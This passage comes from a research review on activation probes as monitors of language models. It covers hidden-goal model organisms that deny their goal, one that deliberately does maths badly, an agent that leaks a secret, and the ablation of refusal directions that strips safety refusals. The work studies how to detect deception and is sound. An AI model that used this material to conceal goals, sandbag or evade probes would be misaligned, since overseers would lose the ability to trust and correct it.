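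Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the Bird Labs organism to test this possibility. One line of its system prompt gives the user's tier, enterprise or free. In held-out tests, the organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise users and in none of 159 answers to free users. It denied the goal under both tiers, and its training included interrogations under both. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.997 for the organism's denials to enterprise users. It flagged 94% of those denials and, at the same threshold, 2% of the denials to free users.

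This is good evidence that the probe doesn't just recognise the organism's weights or the topic of the question, but it doesn't show that the probe reads a belief. The tier line changes whether the organism believes it has the goal, but it also activates everything else that training tied to the enterprise tier, including concealment. The AUROC for free users was still 0.745, whereas a probe that responded only to an active goal should have scored about 0.5. The visible text also differs by one line, so a text monitor given the rule could tell the cases apart.

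No probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the maths organism, even though the organism stated the hidden behaviour in its reasoning before each denial in the test. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the goal when it answers these questions. When an earlier turn contained an example of the organism's bad maths, the axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

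The explanation is plausible, but the example gives the probe textual evidence, because a reader can check the maths. Attributing missed lies to the model lacking the relevant belief also makes the test easier to pass. A measure of belief that didn't depend on the probe or the model's reasoning would make the explanation more convincing.

### Why Cooney and colleagues found weaker detection

Cooney and colleagues doubt that many earlier model organisms hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence of hidden beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just learn to produce the sentence.

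They kept lies from their own 13 organisms only when the written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. One organism, trained to believe that the user is female, used feminine French verb forms when translating a first-person sentence. In such tests, the Qwen3.6 versions of the gender organisms acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time.

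The team then tested two kinds of probes on these organisms. One reads the model's statement, as in earlier research on lie detection. The other, called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it lied. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
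|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still picked up some signal, with AUROCs of 0.75, but the thresholds the team set on ordinary instructions evidently worked poorly for the organisms. The search for the best probe design included an MLP, so too little capacity at a single layer is unlikely to be the main problem.

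To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender organisms' instructions in a prompt. Did-You-Lie worked well on these prompted models, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that training caused its failure on the organisms. The other probe did badly on the prompted models too, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

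Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie on the seven organisms that both groups used. But the axial probe had access to the organisms' reasoning in this comparison, which states the hidden goal, so the result doesn't show that the probe works without textual clues.

The results in the earlier table, which exclude the reasoning, are more relevant. Across the same seven organisms, the median is 0.90 for the axial probe and 0.89 for the linear probes. Since the linear probes did nearly as well, the larger and more varied training set probably explains more of the improvement than capacity does. The studies also used different follow-up questions, honest examples and model versions, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

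### Removing the evidence from the text

Another approach is to delete the words that reveal a behaviour and see whether the probe still works. *The Illusion of Intent* did this with linear probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed.

This shows that the probes depended heavily on those words. But an AUROC below 0.10 means that harmless requests outscored malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the score still carried information about the label. A score with no such information would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The deletions may have made the malicious requests look less harmful than the harmless ones. The paper also tests harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary, which avoids this problem.

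Deleting words also removes evidence the model could use. If a request no longer mentions a weapon, the model is less likely to classify it as harmful, and a probe that accurately read that classification would also give the request a lower score. A fall in AUROC after deletion is therefore weaker evidence about the probe than a comparison with identical texts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that removes the model's reasoning but keeps its answer. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key marked a particular option. Sometimes the model argued for the marked option instead of its original answer, without mentioning the key. The probes had to detect when it then falsely claimed that it would have given the same answer without the key.

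Hollinsworth and colleagues tested four of the models with and without their reasoning in the transcript, and every probe did better when the reasoning was included. The reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so some of the improvement probably came from those mentions.

A probe's capacity, or how much of the input it reads, mattered more here than for hidden goals. Without the reasoning, the linear and MLP probes caught at most 42% of the lies at thresholds set on FIBS. The axial probe caught 53% to 97% on all but the smallest models, with false-alarm rates of at most 7%. But a text monitor given the right answers could also catch many of these lies, so the test doesn't show whether a probe reads the model's state.

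### Predicting an action before it happens

A probe that reads a model's state might warn an operator before the model does anything wrong. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this with an AI agent instructed never to share a secret it holds, such as a password-like token. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in.

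A linear probe read the model's activations at the last token before each of the agent's outputs. Raghav compared outputs only within the same scenario and round, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning that leaks tend to come early. On new conversations with Qwen3 32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, it caught 82% of leaks, while Jev, the commercial text monitor, caught 26% at a similar alarm rate.

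The details are less encouraging for the idea that the probe reads a decision to break the rule:

- A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.96 after training on the same labelled examples. The test contained 38 leaks, so the probe's lead of 0.02 is weak evidence of an advantage.
- The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. It mostly detected that the agent was about to disclose something, whether or not this broke a rule.
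- The warning came late. The probe was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether a conversation would ever contain one.

Raghav adds that earlier attempts at early warning also found weak signals, and that text-based methods often performed as well. An operator who stopped each conversation at its first alarm would also interrupt most of the harmless ones.

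These results don't contradict the hidden-goal results. In Raghav's experiment, one model processed text that was also given to the word-counting classifier, so the classifier could learn from the labels which messages tend to make this agent give in. In the hidden-goal test, two models gave the same denial, so a text classifier had no comparable pattern to learn.

### What carries over to harmful content

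A request has the same harm label for every model, so researchers can't test an ordinary harm probe by holding the text fixed. The evidence on hidden goals shows that a probe can read more than the text, but not that harm probes do. Wang and colleagues' harm probes relied largely on phrasing and trigger words.

The evidence is more relevant to harm that depends on what the model knows or intends. A dangerous answer could look the same whether the model gave it by mistake or on purpose. The closest case among the organisms is the one that deliberately answers maths questions badly, and the probes detected it worst. The hidden-goal probes were also helped by a follow-up question about truthfulness, which may lead the model to assess its earlier answer in a way it otherwise wouldn't. Most harm monitors don't add such a question to the conversations they read.

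Researchers could run a similar test on ordinary models by using labels that depend on the model, such as whether it will help with a borderline request. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) provides a design for this and uses it to study whether a model's answer is correct. One probe reads the activations of the model that the labels describe, and another reads a different model's activations on the same examples. The comparison uses only examples where the two models' outcomes differ. If the first probe does better, the activations it reads probably contain information that the other model couldn't get from the text.

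Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In the test with identical denials, the difference between the two models' activations doesn't change their answer. The hidden goal affects other outputs, such as the recommendations of Bird Labs, but the axial probe could be reading a by-product of the goal that doesn't affect them. To find out, researchers would have to change the part of the activations that the probe reads and check whether the recommendations change.

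## When does a powerful probe compute the answer itself?

A probe computes the answer itself when the activations contain the information needed to work out a label but the model hasn't combined it. With enough capacity, a probe can also memorise which inputs go with which label. In both cases, it can be as accurate as if the model had worked out the label and stored it. Researchers who study grammar in language models debated this problem around 2020, and developers can adapt the controls from that debate to harm probes. The controls can show that a probe's score depends on something the model learned, but not that the model uses it.

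### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

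| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. A probe that can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word can also memorise each word's usual part of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about how well ELMo represents grammar.

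The MLP and linear probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probes often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probes made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate markers for plurals and names into a distinction of its own. If so, it combined features of real activations in the way the product probe combines two signs in the toy example.

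A probe's extra capacity may be useful even when its selectivity is low. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with a selectivity of −0.7 was 92.3% accurate, while a simpler probe was 89.0% accurate. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

Researchers still use selectivity, but it can be hard to interpret because a control score depends on how clearly the activations encode word identity, as well as on the probe's capacity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses selectivity to track what two Pythia models learn during training. For the length and depth of grammatical links, selectivity was negative throughout, because a word's identity is easier to read from the activations than its place in the sentence. It still rose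 steadily, so the models were learning something about both properties. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the view that probes should be simple. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

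I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss, measured in bits, is never below it. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, and restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

The same approach leads to a stranger conclusion:

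1. A model computes its activations from the text. Processing can lose information but never add any, so the activations can't hold more information about a label than the text does.
2. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, someone could therefore recover the text from the activations, which means that the model hasn't lost any information either.
3. The activations and the text therefore hold exactly the same amount of information about the label.

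On this view, a probe that reads harm from the activations is no different from one that learns to compute it. The same argument applies to an untrained model, as long as its activations differ for different texts.

Real probes don't behave like the ideal ones in the argument. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations also reveal the word, so a perfect probe could never do worse with them. But in six of eleven languages, the best probe on BERT's activations left slightly more uncertainty about parts of speech than the best one on fastText vectors. The probes had limited training data, and the information in BERT was harder to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that in standard information theory, additional training examples provide no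 information, because the theory treats the true probabilities as given.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters but leave open how to measure it. Ease of extraction also affects whether a model can use what a probe reads. Suppose a model's activations contained an encrypted copy of each request, with all of the request's information. A probe that could break the code would detect harm perfectly. The model could use the information only if its later layers could break the code too, but the mutual information between the activations and the request would be the same either way.

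### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow a powerful probe but measure the effort it needs. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs to encode them, but Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the code must also account for the bits needed to convey it.

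In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has every label:

length = t₁·log₂K − log₂p₁(block 2) − log₂p₂(block 3) − …

Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p₁(block 2) is the probability that a probe trained on the first block assigns to the correct labels in the second block.

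Suppose 1,000 requests are labelled harmful or harmless, and sending the labels for the first block of 100 takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on that block assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for each of the other 900, sending those labels takes 900 × 0.152 ≈ 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the probability is only 0.6, they take 663 bits, for a total of 763. Sending every label without a probe takes 1,000 bits. A probe that becomes accurate only after many examples therefore has a long code.

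Voita and Titov repeated the test with arbitrary tags on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On the first layer above the word vectors, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy for real tags with a code length of 96 kilobits, and 91.9% for arbitrary tags with a code length of 515 kilobits. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight cases, but their code was never shorter.

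The other version sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes units that don't help enough to justify sending them. On the model's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for arbitrary tags.

Learning curves provide similar information for current harm probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained two probe architectures on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels. Error fell towards a floor as the number of labels grew, and larger models had lower floors. An online code is closely related to the area under such a curve, so it would favour a probe that reaches the same error with far fewer labels.

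A short code shows that a label is easy to learn from the activations, but the model may not use that label, since a by-product that no later layer uses can be just as easy to learn.

### Recovering a property after removing it

The dispute matters most when researchers try to remove a property from the activations and then check what is left. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, did this with models that predict the properties of molecules, to separate a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) from the arrangement of those atoms. Steier described composition with six numbers: the shares of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the total number of atoms. Steier then used linear regression to predict each activation coordinate from these numbers and subtracted the predictions.

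Two kinds of probe were then used to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an R² of about −0.003 (a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95 across six models.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that molecules contain 0, 1 or 3 nitrogen atoms, equally often, and that one activation coordinate holds the square of this number:

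| Nitrogen atoms | Activation | Best linear fit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.57 | 0.43 |

The remainder has no linear correlation with the number of atoms, so a linear probe can do no better than predict the average. But the three remainders all differ, so a decision tree with two thresholds recovers the number of atoms exactly.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of test. That makes sense for measuring what a linear probe can still read, but the linear probe scored near zero because of how Steier removed composition, so its score isn't evidence that the information is gone. The trees' scores show that composition was still in the activations in another form. Neither result shows which form, if any, the model uses.

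The same problem could mislead someone who studies harm probes. If a researcher removes every linear trace of the model's plan to refuse, an MLP might still detect harmful requests by rebuilding the plan from nonlinear traces. The researcher could then mistakenly conclude that the MLP reads an independent judgement of harm. To check for this, the researcher could train the same MLP to predict refusals from the activations that remain after the removal.

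### Controls for a harm probe

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to run. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to permute the training labels at random, retrain the probe and test it against the correct labels. If the probe still beats chance, the evaluation is probably at fault, for instance because someone chose the best of many layers on the test data. A related control task caught six false positives in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026). An MLP probe appeared to decode the colours of objects, with the right answer among its top ten predictions more than 82% of the time, but it was relying on how often each colour occurred.

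Plain shuffling is a weak test of memorisation, because a request that the probe memorised in training shouldn't appear in the test data. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in training and test data. In harm data, topics, templates and source collections recur instead, so a closer equivalent would give each of these groups one arbitrary label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design with positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning as the groups. It also shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. A harm probe that passed both tests would be doing more than recognising groups, but it could still be relying on words that differ between the harmful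 and harmless requests within a group.

Another control applies the same probe to an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. Such a copy is a demanding baseline because information about the tokens survives the random layers. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer was the advantage over 100 untrained copies statistically significant. The p-value of this test is

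p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

so a developer needs at least 19 copies to reach 0.05. The gap can be larger for other features. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method that looks for features in individual activation coordinates scored 0.801 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.608 on an untrained copy.

A powerful probe can hide the difference between trained and untrained models. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's first layer and from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe was 0.9 points less accurate on the untrained network, but an MLP probe was only 0.2 points less accurate. A harm probe that does clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained one depends on something the model learned. This could be a judgement of harm, but it could also be a topic, a writing style or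 an upcoming refusal.

Training the same probe on sentence embeddings tests whether it needs this particular model's activations. When Mishra and colleagues made this comparison at the end of the instruction, an MLP did about equally well on both. If the probe did clearly better on activations, that would show it gets more from them than from that embedding with the same labels, but a better text classifier might still match it. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the text contains everything needed to predict any label that depends only on the text, so an advantage can only mean that the activations make the label easier to learn. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies probes for leaked test questions, therefore requires a comparison with the strongest available surface-text classifier, alongside a control with random labels.

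In a capacity sweep, a developer trains probes of increasing capacity on the same activations and labels. Capacity can be measured by the number of hidden units or, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes, by polynomial degree, whose steps don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If the linear probe matches the largest one, the score doesn't depend on the extra capacity. If the score jumps at degree two, the label depends on an interaction between features, but the jump doesn't show whether the model or the probe computes that interaction.

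A sweep can also show whether a linear probe failed only for lack of capacity. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks trained on formal tasks, linear probes read one property poorly in some networks. An MLP probe found nothing more and generally did worse, scoring 0.525 against 0.560 in one layer. A sweep should also vary the number of labels, because this can change the outcome of a comparison. Mishra and colleagues tested activation probes at the end of the instruction. With 500 examples per class, the best of these had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. The activation probes had caught up by 2,000 examples per class.

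The last control holds out whole categories of harm. For example, a developer might train the probe without any requests about malware and then test it on them. If the probe succeeds, it hasn't only memorised the vocabulary of its training categories. But the held-out requests may share a style with the training requests, and the model would probably refuse both, so the probe could succeed by detecting the style or the upcoming refusal. The harmless test requests also need to cover new topics, because otherwise the probe could do well by flagging anything unlike the harmless requests in its training data.

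### Selectivity and use

A probe can pass all of these controls and still read a feature that the model doesn't use. In the toy example, the sign b is such a feature for Model 1. Selectivity measures how a probe gets its answer, and the experiment doesn't involve the layers that would have to use the feature.

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because only a nonlinear probe can read it. Model 2, for example, uses the product of the two signs, even though a linear probe can't read it.

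The choice of label can matter too, as it did for a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Early probes for whether a square was black, white or empty worked well only when they were nonlinear, and changing the board state they recovered also changed the network's predicted moves. Linear probes later succeeded with labels that described each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, much as the toy label depends on two signs. The nonlinear probes had probably been combining the two themselves. The network did track the board, but by each disc's owner rather than its colour.

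Nadaf reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the activations led the model to the right answer even though the logit lens could not recover that answer at any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to intermediate activations. An MLP probe could recover the answer in five of the ten cases, which Nadaf takes to mean that the model encodes it nonlinearly in those five. But a trained linear probe might succeed where the logit lens fails, and the added vector may work without involving anything the MLP probe reads.

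## What happens when the features a linear probe reads are removed or changed?

Removing or changing the features a linear probe reads sometimes changes the model's behaviour, and sometimes has no effect even though the probe is highly accurate. Removing one direction from a chat model's activations can stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so chat models use some of what separates harmful from harmless text. But the direction a probe reads can differ from the one that controls behaviour, and every kind of intervention can give misleading results.

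### Three interventions

The weights of a linear probe point in one direction in the space of activations. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction, so that v·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Researchers change this component in three ways and then let the remaining layers run:

- Ablation removes the component: h′ = h − (v·h)v
- Steering adds to it: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength
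- An interchange intervention replaces it with its value on another input: h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

Ablation tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour. Steering tests whether a push along v is sufficient to produce the behaviour. An interchange tests whether naturally occurring values of v·h carry a property from one input to another. For example, if v encodes harm, moving the component from a harmful request into a harmless one should make the model refuse.

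A tiny network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how the results can differ. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The table gives the output for x = 1 after each intervention. The interchange uses the value from a run with x = 5.

| Direction | Can a probe read x? | After ablation | After adding 1 | After interchange |
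|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | no | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| h₃ | yes | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A probe on h₁ is perfectly accurate, but the network does not use h₁. In normal operation h₂ is always 0 and so carries no information, yet steering along it changes the output. Only h₃ is both decodable and used by the network.

### Directions for harm and refusal

The best-known intervention on harm-related activations comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then kept the vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little change to other behaviour.

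The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. After the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models mostly stopped refusing and often gave unsafe replies. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

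Refusal in these models therefore depends on something along this direction, and adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a judgement of harm, because the two means differ in both harm and refusal, as in Latent Guard, and the team also selected the vector for its effect on refusal. The experiment also doesn't show that a probe trained to detect harm reads the same direction.

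Other directions also control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that steer refusal about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacks an ability. These directions differed but had similar effects when added, and several components of refusal remained after ablation. So a successful intervention identifies one way to control a behaviour, and there may be others.

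A model can also stop refusing while its activations still reveal what a request is about. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) edited one layer in each of three chat models so that the layer's attention and MLP could no longer write to the refusal direction. Newly trained probes for moral content still had an accuracy of 1.0 in all three. In one model, refusals on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to 0%, while its score on 48 moral questions changed by only 0.02. A probe for moral content would therefore not show an operator that such a model had stopped refusing.

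*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to testing a harm probe by ablating learned harm directions in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B while the models wrote their replies. Ablation at one middle layer lowered the refusal rate substantially, but ablation at layer 4 or 30 changed it by only 5 to 8 percentage points. A probe on a late layer might therefore read harm accurately after most of the decision to refuse has happened.

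Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate a model's judgement of harm from its refusal. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and compared it with a refusal direction. Adding either direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

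They therefore added a question to each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model usually answered "No" for harmless instructions. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can thus change both whether a model refuses and how it answers a question about harm, as expected if the direction carried a judgement that the model uses for both.

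The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* was posted on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The research team replied that the refusal direction may directly produce words associated with refusal, possibly including "No". Steering could then keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement changed. The question task also only adds directions, so it shows that the harmfulness direction can change the answer, but not that the models need it to recognise harm.

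Mishra and colleagues found that probe scores at the end of an instruction are mostly independent of which model refuses, so it was unclear whether models use the judgement that the probes read. Zhao and colleagues' steering results make it more plausible that they do, at least for the direction that was steered, but a linear probe trained on the same activations may learn a different direction.

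### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested which parts of a linear probe's direction affect a model's behaviour in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). Their probe separates true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer incorrectly, gave it factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False".

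They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. If f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The team ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|. The other measured how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in f_i. The two lists had little in common:

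| Features taken from each list | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

About 12% of the probe's top features were also among the features the output was most sensitive to, which is far more than expected by chance but still a small minority.

The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution, f_i·d_i, from the activation at layer 20. A flip means the model's answer changed from "True" to "False" or vice versa. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

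| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the best-aligned ones, but changed the probe's score much less. The shared features also made up less of the activation, 5.7% of its length compared with 13.9%, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap narrowed when the team chose a slightly larger set of features on one half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number of features favoured only by the probe flipped 8.5%.

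Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along that direction, even though many of the features best aligned with it have little effect.

Alignment with the probe ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature can rank high while adding almost nothing to the probe's scores. To correct for this, the team learned a small set of features that reproduces the probe's scores on real statements. Only three of the top 16 features in this set were also among the 16 best aligned with the probe. Removing the set's top 16 caused the most flips and changed the probe's score the most. In this experiment, then, the features that contributed most to the score also mattered most for behaviour. This is stronger evidence against explaining a probe by its weights alone than against the probe itself.

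In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may represent a judgement that a statement is true or a general tendency to answer "True". It is similarly hard to tell whether a feature represents a judgement of harm or a plan to refuse.

The main results cover one model, one layer, one linear probe and one SAE, and they concern truth rather than harm. The SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly, so its features could miss part of what the probe reads.

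### Why an accurate probe can point in an unused direction

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) attribute part of the gap between what probes read and what models use to how developers fit the probes. They study regression probes, which predict a number rather than a class. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty to that error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights.

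To see where the weights go, describe each activation by its principal components. These are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. The best weight on each direction then doesn't depend on the others. For example j, let z_j be the coordinate along one such direction and f_j the number to predict, both shifted to have mean zero. The weight w on this direction minimises

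Σ(w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when Σz_j(w·z_j − f_j) + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Suppose that z has nothing to do with f. In a finite sample, their covariance still won't be exactly zero. It will typically be about σ_z·σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations. Without a penalty, the weight is then about

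σ_z·σ_f/(√n·σ_z²) = σ_f/(σ_z·√n)

The probe gives an irrelevant direction a larger weight the less the activations vary along it. In an example with 8,000 texts and σ_f = 1, one direction has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target.

| Direction | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
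|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the unrelated direction more than four times the weight of the related one. This weight barely affects the predictions, because a weight of 1.1 times a typical coordinate of 0.01 is only 0.011. The probe therefore stays accurate, but an intervention along its weight vector moves the activation mainly in the unrelated direction. With the penalty, the weight on the unrelated direction almost disappears.

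Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B uses the direction that a linear probe reads, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe predicted each person's birth year from the activation at the last token of their name. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's and asked the model to complete "was born in 19". If the model uses this direction for birth years, its answer should move to the first person's decade. The intervention loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and that decade, measured in decades.

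| Direction | Squared error in predicting the birth year | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probe predicted birth year best on the data it was fitted to, but intervening along its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. The ridge direction roughly halved the loss. The team found the direction in the last row by optimising the outcome of interchanges directly. The ridge direction was 26° from it, while the least-squares direction was nearly perpendicular to it, at 85°. Even the best direction gave only partial control, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half decades.

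The error of a least-squares probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem. Such a test would have missed it in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. There, the least-squares probe predicted held-out examples with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but steering with it had virtually no effect on the output.

The penalty can be too weak or too strong, and in Llama the intervention loss rose again once λ became too large. The team chose λ by the intervention loss on the same data it reports, which somewhat favours ridge, though it had only about a dozen candidates to choose from. The study covers one language model and one property. Harm probes are mostly classifiers, to which the derivation doesn't directly apply, and they are often trained with a penalty already.

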